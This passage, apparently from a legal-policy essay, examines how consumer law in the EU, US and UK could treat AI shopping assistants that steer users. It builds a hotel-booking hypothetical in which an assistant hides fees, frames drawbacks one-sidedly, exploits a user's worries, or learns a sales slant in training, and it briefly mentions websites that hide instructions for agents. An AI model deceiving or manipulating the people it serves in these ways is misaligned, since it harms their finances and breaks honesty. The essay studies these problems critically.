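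The draft treats an agent as acting for its user, so people keep their consumer rights even when software does all the buying. A US appeals court started from a comparable premise in August 2026, when it threw out a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent made by Perplexity. On the evidence before it, the court held that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under US computer-misuse law.

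Article 27 relaxes the duties to provide information when software acts on both sides of a sale. This is sensible insofar as a software agent does not need a prominent button. Article 26 does not apply to financial services, although a bad loan can cost a consumer far more than a bad hotel booking.

### Busch's case for loyal agents

Busch argued for rules of this kind before the Commission proposed them, including in *Consumer Law for AI Agents* (Busch, 2025). According to Dolejš, the Commission's impact assessment draws on Busch's work, and Busch considers these articles the most innovative part of the draft. He is therefore partly praising his own idea, though he argued for it in detail.

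Busch begins with EU consumer law's assumption that a human reads the information and clicks the button. An AI agent might buy through a direct connection between two computer systems, without encountering a button. It could also read disclosures that would overwhelm a person, and may be immune to countdown timers and guilt-inducing links. Busch calls this immunity plausible but unproven, because researchers have not settled whether language models share human biases.

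The agent's provider may have its own interests, however, such as selling its own products or taking money from partners, and users cannot see how the agent reaches its decisions. An agent with access to someone's calendar, email and purchases would also know a great deal about that person's weak points. Busch therefore proposes "loyalty by design" duties and disclosure of commercial relationships, which Dolejš reports are meant to prevent AI agents from becoming "double agents".

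Busch cites a survey in which 63% of EU consumers used AI tools to compare offers or learn about products, and forecasts that AI agents could handle 10% to 20% of online sales by 2030. Companies that sell or use such technology, including Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, supported or contributed to the project behind his paper, but the research centre that published it says they are not responsible for its content.

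Busch's diagnosis is convincing, but the draft adopts only part of his remedy. He thinks agents will probably need limits on manipulative design and attention to how their providers earn money, as well as transparency. Article 26 relies mainly on disclosure and confirmation. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labels removed little of the persuasive chatbot's influence. A user who learns that a €140 hotel pays commission may also approve it without knowing that an equally quiet one cost €120. Showing the best offer from a hotel that pays no commission would probably help more, as a reminder of the rival's price did in one of the drip-pricing experiments.

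Two kinds of assistant would fall largely outside Article 26. One is a chatbot that recommends products but cannot buy them, like the one in the book experiment. The other is an agent whose provider takes no commission but trains it on completed purchases, perhaps because sales make the service look successful. Such an agent may learn to oversell, but there is no payment to disclose. A court might call the training goal a conflict of interest, but the article refers to a conflict involving the seller.

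A duty of loyalty also doesn't protect an agent from being misled by outsiders. Busch describes websites that hide instructions for an agent in their text, and images altered in ways that no human would notice but that change what the agent "sees". He asks whether the existing rules on misleading practices, which protect people from exploitation of human biases, will still work when the target is software.

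### The AI Act's higher threshold

The EU already bans some manipulation by AI. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited AI systems that meet four conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
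3. This causes people to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to someone, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

In its guidelines of February 2025, the Commission interprets the ban as covering manipulative tactics that an assistant picked up in training, although the word "purposefully" might seem to exclude them. The Commission recognises that a system can learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, for example because people rate manipulative replies highly. The guidelines do not bind courts, but this reading fits how developers train assistants.

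The requirement of significant harm excludes most commercial steering. The chatbot that secretly promoted books arguably met the first three conditions, but the harm was at most an unsuitable cheap book. Few authorities would call an extra €20 for a hotel room significant harm to the guest. An authority could add up the harm from a million such bookings, since the ban also mentions harm to groups and scale is a relevant factor under the guidelines. But the severity and duration of the harm are also factors, and the Act's preamble states that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

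The ban is better suited to companion chatbots that damage people's health. The guidelines' examples include an app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. William Fry's *World Consumer Rights Day Part 1* suggests the ban could also cover some addictive designs, but the companion app that delays a goodbye by half a minute would fall well below the threshold.

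Consumer law is more useful than the AI Act for judging ordinary framing, because it covers practices that are likely to change a decision, even if they cause no significant harm. According to the AI Act's preamble, the two are complementary. Busch finds Article 5(1)(a) of the Act comparatively vague, and noted in July 2026 that its application to shopping agents remained untested.

### Dates of application

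The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions and can amend any of these articles.

Under Article 40, the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers a short time for companies to redesign their websites. Busch and colleagues' collection refers to a timetable under which the whole regulation would bind companies by 2030 at the latest. This is compatible with the 12-month period. Nobody knows how long the negotiations will take, but if the regulation entered into force at the end of 2028, for instance, companies would have to comply from the end of 2029.

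### The DeepSeek case under existing law

Until then, authorities have to use the 2005 directive, which Italy has already applied to a chatbot. In June 2025 the Italian competition authority, which also fined Compass Banca, opened an investigation into DeepSeek, a Chinese company with an AI assistant of the same name. The authority suspected that DeepSeek had not warned users clearly, immediately and intelligibly enough that its assistant could produce false or invented information.

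The authority objected to an omission, arguing in substance that people need to know about this risk when they decide whether to use the service and how far to rely on it. It therefore did not have to find a user whom a particular answer had misled. Kentucky later made a similar argument about Character.AI's undisclosed risks.

DeepSeek offered commitments, and in January 2026 the authority announced that it had accepted them and closed the case. The company agreed to display clearer warnings in Italian, including where people chat, and to work on reducing false answers. The authority made these commitments binding, with fines of up to €10 million for breaking them. It did not find that DeepSeek had broken the law, and it imposed no fine.

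The investigation took about half a year, much less than the disputes over Cineplex's booking fee and Amazon Prime. Because the investigation ended in a settlement, no court has tested the theory. The remedy may have changed users' behaviour very little, judging by the experiment on warning labels for flattering chatbots.

The same reasoning could apply to steering. If a company must tell people that its assistant makes mistakes, it should arguably also have to tell them that it rewards the assistant for sales. An Italian authority would not have to wait for the Digital Fairness Act to bring such a case, but it would need the company's training records to prove it.

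## Applying the tests to one conversation

A user asks a booking site's assistant for a hotel under $150 a night. Hotel A costs $129 plus a mandatory $35 fee, for a total of $164. Hotel B costs $149 with everything included, so only B is within the limit. The rooms are similar, and at each hotel about one reviewer in twenty complained of noise. Hotel A has paid the site for promotion. The site has instructed its assistant to favour A and has not told users about the payment.

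The assistant could do this in several ways, or could learn to do it without any payment or instruction:

- Omitted fee: "Hotel A has rooms at $129 and hotel B at $149." The user books A and learns about the fee at the front desk.
- Late fee: The assistant opens with the same sentence, but gives the $164 total after the user has chosen A and entered their details.
- One-sided drawbacks: "A comes to $164 and B to $149. Some guests at B complained about noise."
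- Pressed worry: The user has mentioned being out of work and dreading an interview. The assistant gives both totals and adds, "A is five minutes from your interview and B is ten. You've been out of work for months. Is $15 worth the risk?"
- Trained slant: The wording is the same as in the one-sided reply, but A has paid nothing extra and nobody told the assistant to favour it. The site earns 15% of every booking and rewarded the assistant in training for the commission it brought in. A booking at A earns $24.60 and one at B earns $22.35, so wording that favoured A scored slightly higher.

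### How each reply fares

The table shows the likely result if an enforcer challenged each reply, assuming all these laws applied to the site. "Price bans" refers to the UK's ban on drip pricing and the FTC's fee rule for lodging. The last two columns cover proposals that are not in force.

| Reply | US deception | US unfairness | Current EU tests | Price bans | FTC proposal | EU proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
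| Omitted fee | Breach | Probable breach | Breach | Breach | Probable breach | Breach |
| Late fee | Probable breach | Arguable | Probable breach | Breach | Probable breach | Probable breach |
| One-sided drawbacks | Probable breach | Unlikely | Probable breach | No breach | Probable breach | Probable breach |
| Pressed worry | Unlikely | Unlikely | Arguable | No breach | Probable breach | Arguable |
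| Trained slant | Probable breach | Unlikely | Probable breach | No breach | Arguable | Probable breach |

The price bans settle the two replies about the fee, since the first price is $129 and guests cannot avoid paying $164.

The general tests give much the same result, and they are easier to apply to a conversation than to a web page. If someone asks for a hotel under $150 and an assistant offers a room at $129, the assistant implies that the room qualifies, which it doesn't. A web page that lists the same room at $129 makes no claim about anyone's budget.

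Unfairness depends on when the guest finds out about the fee. A guest who first hears of it at the front desk late at night can hardly avoid it, but the case is weaker if they see the $164 price before paying and can still go back to B. A guest who would otherwise have booked B is $15 a night worse off, even though the bill is $35 more than they expected. Over 100,000 nights, the $15 loss adds up to $1.5 million.

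The one-sided reply gives both totals and contains nothing false, but it wrongly suggests that B is the noisier hotel. Under the deception test, the reply omits the material fact that guests complained about A just as often. EU law leads to the same result because disproportionate emphasis can mislead. The verdict depends on reviews that the user never sees, since the same words would be a fair warning if only one guest in a hundred had complained about A.

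Salvi and colleagues observed this behavior in the book experiment, where chatbots told to persuade added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books more often than to sponsored ones, by 55 percentage points.

The reply that presses on the user's worry is the hardest to challenge, because the user knows both prices and both distances and so has no obvious false belief. Emotional pressure to buy appears on many lists of dark patterns, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Future of Manipulative Design Regulation* points out that not everything on those lists is harmful or deceptive enough to break the law. An EU authority could argue that the site used undue influence by exploiting a misfortune, and months without work might count as one. But one question about $15 is weak evidence that the user could no longer make an informed decision. The word "manipulate" in the proposed Digital Fairness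 Act would fit better if courts accept that a chatbot's wording is part of an interface.

The FTC's 2026 proposal on steering lets an enforcer avoid this difficulty. This user set an explicit objective, a price under $150, and the site secretly pursued another. But the theory covers only the hidden payment. If the site disclosed the payment prominently enough, it could keep pressuring the user with the line about being out of work.

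If the slant came from training, the site can say that nobody intended it. That makes no difference to the deception test or to an EU order to stop, because the user reads the same words as in the one-sided reply and gets the same wrong impression. Intent matters more under the FTC's proposal, which exempts technical errors. Somebody did decide to reward commission, though not to make B sound noisy.

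### Who is responsible for the words

A company might also try to deny responsibility for what its assistant wrote. Air Canada did so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week of booking the first, but Air Canada refused the refund.

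Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference "whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot". Customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

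Moffatt won under the law of negligent misrepresentation, which compensates people for losses caused by careless statements. A claimant must show that:

- the company owed them a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it made the statement carelessly;
- they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

None of this requires an intention to mislead. A guest could make the same argument against the booking site over the omitted fee, and a link to A's terms would probably not protect the site.

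The decision is a modest precedent. Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal, Air Canada gave no reasons for its main argument, and the chatbot's answer was wrong rather than slanted. The duty of care also came from the commercial relationship between the airline and its customer. A booking site has a similar relationship with its users, but the developer of a free general-purpose assistant might deny having one.

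The hotel guest's larger obstacle is the small size of the loss. The tribunal tries to put claimants in the position they would have been in without the misleading statement, and this guest would have been in hotel B with an extra $15. Few people would file a claim for that, so cases like this need an enforcement agency or a class action.

Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chat, which many users wouldn't have. But when Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, the tribunal assumed that the evidence would not have helped the airline. Courts could apply the same reasoning to a company that keeps logs of its assistant's conversations and declines to produce them.

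### Proof when the wording is personal

A screenshot proves what one user read, but the assistant may have written something different for the next user. In *Deception by Design*, the law professor Lauren Willis identifies this as a general problem with automated marketing. Willis argues that whenever deceiving customers is profitable, software that optimises only for profit will end up deceiving them, even if nobody intends it. The software also produces so many personalised versions of the marketing that the usual ways of proving deception no longer work.

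An enforcer normally picks an advertisement, then asks an expert to assess it or shows it to a sample of consumers. This works when everyone saw the same page. But the assistant wrote the line about being out of work for an unemployed user who had an interview coming up. If an investigator showed the line to 500 people recruited online, most would have no interview to worry about and might not be affected by it. The experiment would then understate the line's effect on that user.

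Willis suggests two ways for courts to adapt existing law:

- If customers made a purchase while holding a false belief about something material, courts would presume that the business that benefited had caused the belief. The business could show that it came from somewhere else.
- Courts would treat profiting from customers' confusion as unfair, whatever caused it.

In both cases, an enforcer would study what customers believed when they bought, without needing to find the exact sentence that misled each of them. For the booking site, the enforcer could ask a sample of A's guests what they expected to pay. If many answered $129, the site would have to show that they got the figure elsewhere, perhaps from A's own advertising, though under the broader rule even that would not be a defence.

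The broader rule seems too strict, since some customers are confused about almost any product. The presumption is easier to defend because the site has the logs and can best find out where a belief came from. The presumption would also give companies a reason to change how they train their assistants. Willis expects businesses to aim first for accurate customer beliefs, then for as much profit as they can make within that limit.

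Neither rule would cover the assistant pressing on the user's worry, because the user's beliefs are accurate. Willis leaves this kind of manipulation aside, saying that society has not agreed where to draw the line.

### Advice without a booking

Suppose the assistant cannot book rooms and only recommends A. The law can deal with this fairly easily, because the deception test covers anything likely to affect what people do about a product, and EU law counts even entering a shop as a transactional decision.

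Evidence is harder to find because the sale happens on another site. *Straight to the Product* (2026) tracked people from assistants' answers to online shops. After 9.3% of answers that named a specific product, the person searched for that product by name, about 24 times the usual rate. The shops' systems recorded the visits that followed as ordinary search traffic. A seller may therefore have no record connecting an assistant's wording to the sale, whereas StubHub had such a record for every visitor. An authority would need data that follow the same people across sites, as the paper's did.

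Much of an assistant's advice is also a matter of opinion. Nobody can check "A would suit you better" against a price list, and it is unclear whether an assistant can honestly believe it. An enforcer can avoid the question of belief by examining what the opinion is based on. If the assistant recommends A when A pays and B when B pays, the recommendation depends on the payment, and a site that presents it as a judgement about the user's needs misrepresents its basis.

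That approach doesn't work for the trained slant, because there is no payment to switch. An enforcer could instead measure how the wording affects what people choose.

### Comparing choices

For the hotel request, the comparison would have four steps:

1. Write a reference presentation, such as a table with each hotel's total price, rating, distance from the user's destination and rate of noise complaints.
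2. Randomly show users with similar requests either the assistant's usual reply or the table.
3. Record which hotel each user picks. Before they pay, ask what they think A costs and which hotel they think is noisier.
4. Compare the two groups' choices and beliefs.

The choices measure influence, as in StubHub's experiment. The questions about beliefs apply Willis's idea of looking at what customers think when they buy.

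Suppose 40% of users would choose A after seeing the table, perhaps because they like it enough to go over their limit, and 52% would choose it after reading the assistant's reply. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.52. Using 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the wording has no effect, and using 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The test therefore needs 7.84 × 0.4896 ÷ 0.0144, or about 267 people per version.

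A large booking site could find 534 suitable users quickly, and an authority could afford to recruit them. Salvi and colleagues, who wanted to detect differences of about 10 points, planned for 400 people per group and paid each participant $2 plus a bonus. At that rate, 534 people would cost about $1,070 before bonuses.

If a test of this size showed a rise of 12 points, the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 20 points. Detecting smaller effects takes far more people, such as over 1,000 per version for a rise from 40% to 46%.

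Personal wording makes detection even harder. Suppose 2% of users have confided a worry to the assistant, and it presses on that worry only with them, raising the share of them who choose A from 40% to 80%. Among all users, the share rises only to 40.8%, and detecting that increase takes about 59,000 people per version. If the test included only the affected users, about 20 per version would be enough.

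Usually only the company can find those users in its logs. An outside investigator can invent a user who has lost a job and see whether the assistant's wording changes, but can't learn from that what a real person would choose.

### Influence is not yet wrongdoing

A rise of 12 points would mean that the wording changed the choice of at least 12 users in every 100, but not that the site had wronged them. The assistant may have helped people choose better by mentioning A's free breakfast, which the table left out. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* therefore reports separately which product an assistant selects and how well that product serves the simulated shopper.

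The answers about beliefs help tell these cases apart. Suppose 30% of users think B is noisier after reading the assistant's reply, compared with 8% of those who saw the table. The reply has then given a false belief to about 22 more users in every 100. This comparison also removes the main objection to Willis's broader rule, because the site is not held responsible for the 8% who would have been confused anyway.

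If both groups have equally accurate beliefs but choose differently, the cause could be a good reason, a pleasant tone or pressure that plays on a worry. It is impossible to tell which from the numbers, so someone has to read the conversations.

An enforcer can also check the assistant's wording against the user's own request. If the wording leads more people to exceed a limit they set, the enforcer can object without deciding which hotel is better. The site could reply that these people changed their minds and found A worth the extra money. That is possible, and most of the readers who had kept a sponsored book still kept it after learning about the promotion.

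The site could also break the law without changing anyone's choice. If the same share of users would choose A whether or not they saw the fee, those who book without seeing it still pay $35 more than they expected. And if the wording pushes some users towards A and others away from it, the overall share may not change.

### Who picks the reference presentation

The size of the measured effect depends on the reference presentation. In the book experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book after talking to the persuading chatbot. The effect is 34 percentage points if the reference is the neutral chatbot, 39 if it is the search engine, and 41 if it is a random choice, which would have produced a sponsored book 20% of the time. A company would prefer the neutral chatbot because it gives the smallest effect. The company has a good case, since that comparison isolates the wording, but the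 neutral chatbot also listed sponsored books first, which slightly favoured them.

A regulator can require the total price. For other features of a hotel, a fair reference would give the same facts about both hotels in random order. Someone still has to decide which facts to include, and leaving out breakfast or noise could change the result. For advice on taste or politics, there may be no acceptable reference, the objection that Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) made to the FTC's proposal.

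The company could propose the reference, since it knows its product, and the authority could reject a biased one. They should agree on it before anyone sees the results. Salvi and colleagues registered their predictions before collecting data, so they had to report that "Sponsored" labels had not reduced persuasion, contrary to their prediction. A company that could choose its reference after seeing the results would not be constrained in this way.

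The site could keep a livelier description than the reference wording in its normal service, as long as users came away with equally accurate beliefs. That would leave it much more freedom than a rule on how assistants must describe hotels, and might reduce the conflict with free speech.

### Whether a warning is enough

The site might argue that it had warned its users. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings using a very similar choice. Participants planned a trip to Paris with an AI assistant, which offered them two real hotels. The assistant was told to describe one warmly in two or three sentences as "a boutique gem" and the other in a single plain sentence. The favoured hotel cost more and had worse Google ratings, and participants could follow links to check.

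About 15 of the 30 people who received no warning (50%) chose the favoured hotel, compared with about 4 of the 30 (13%) who received an immediate warning from a separate program. The warning included the name of the suspected tactic and a question about the exchange, but no recommendation of either hotel.

Other kinds of warning had less effect. The table covers every choice in the experiment where the assistant used a dark pattern, including choices in a second task.

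| Warning | Share of manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing plus a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Immediate warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Immediate warning that required a written answer | 63.0% |

Only the warning that users could dismiss had a statistically significant effect. The groups were too small to show that the others were useless, but there is no sign that making people write an answer helped.

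These results are promising, but nobody had to pay for the hotel or sleep in it. No group saw neutral descriptions, so the experiment measured how well the warning worked, not how much the biased description had changed people's choices. In the group with the successful warning, the program also raised about four alarms per participant at points where the researchers had planned no manipulation. People might put up with that for half an hour but ignore the alarms after a month. Poonsiriwong and colleagues add that such a program is itself a second layer of persuasion, so someone independent would have to check it too.

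A label written by the seller is a weaker safeguard. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment barely changed the chatbots' tactics, and some chatbots even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. After the researchers explained the promotion, people who had seen the labels stopped wanting their books about as often as people who had not, so they had apparently learned little from the labels. Labels that merely identify a chatbot as AI may even backfire by deepening people's trust. Krook cites growing evidence of this effect, although the label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment made almost no difference.

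A court should therefore judge a warning by its effect, measured with the same comparison of choices. The site has a good defence if 52% of users choose A without the warning and 41% choose it with the warning, but not if the figure only falls to 50%. For this request, the most useful warning is probably a plain one, such as "A is $14 over your limit, and B is within it."
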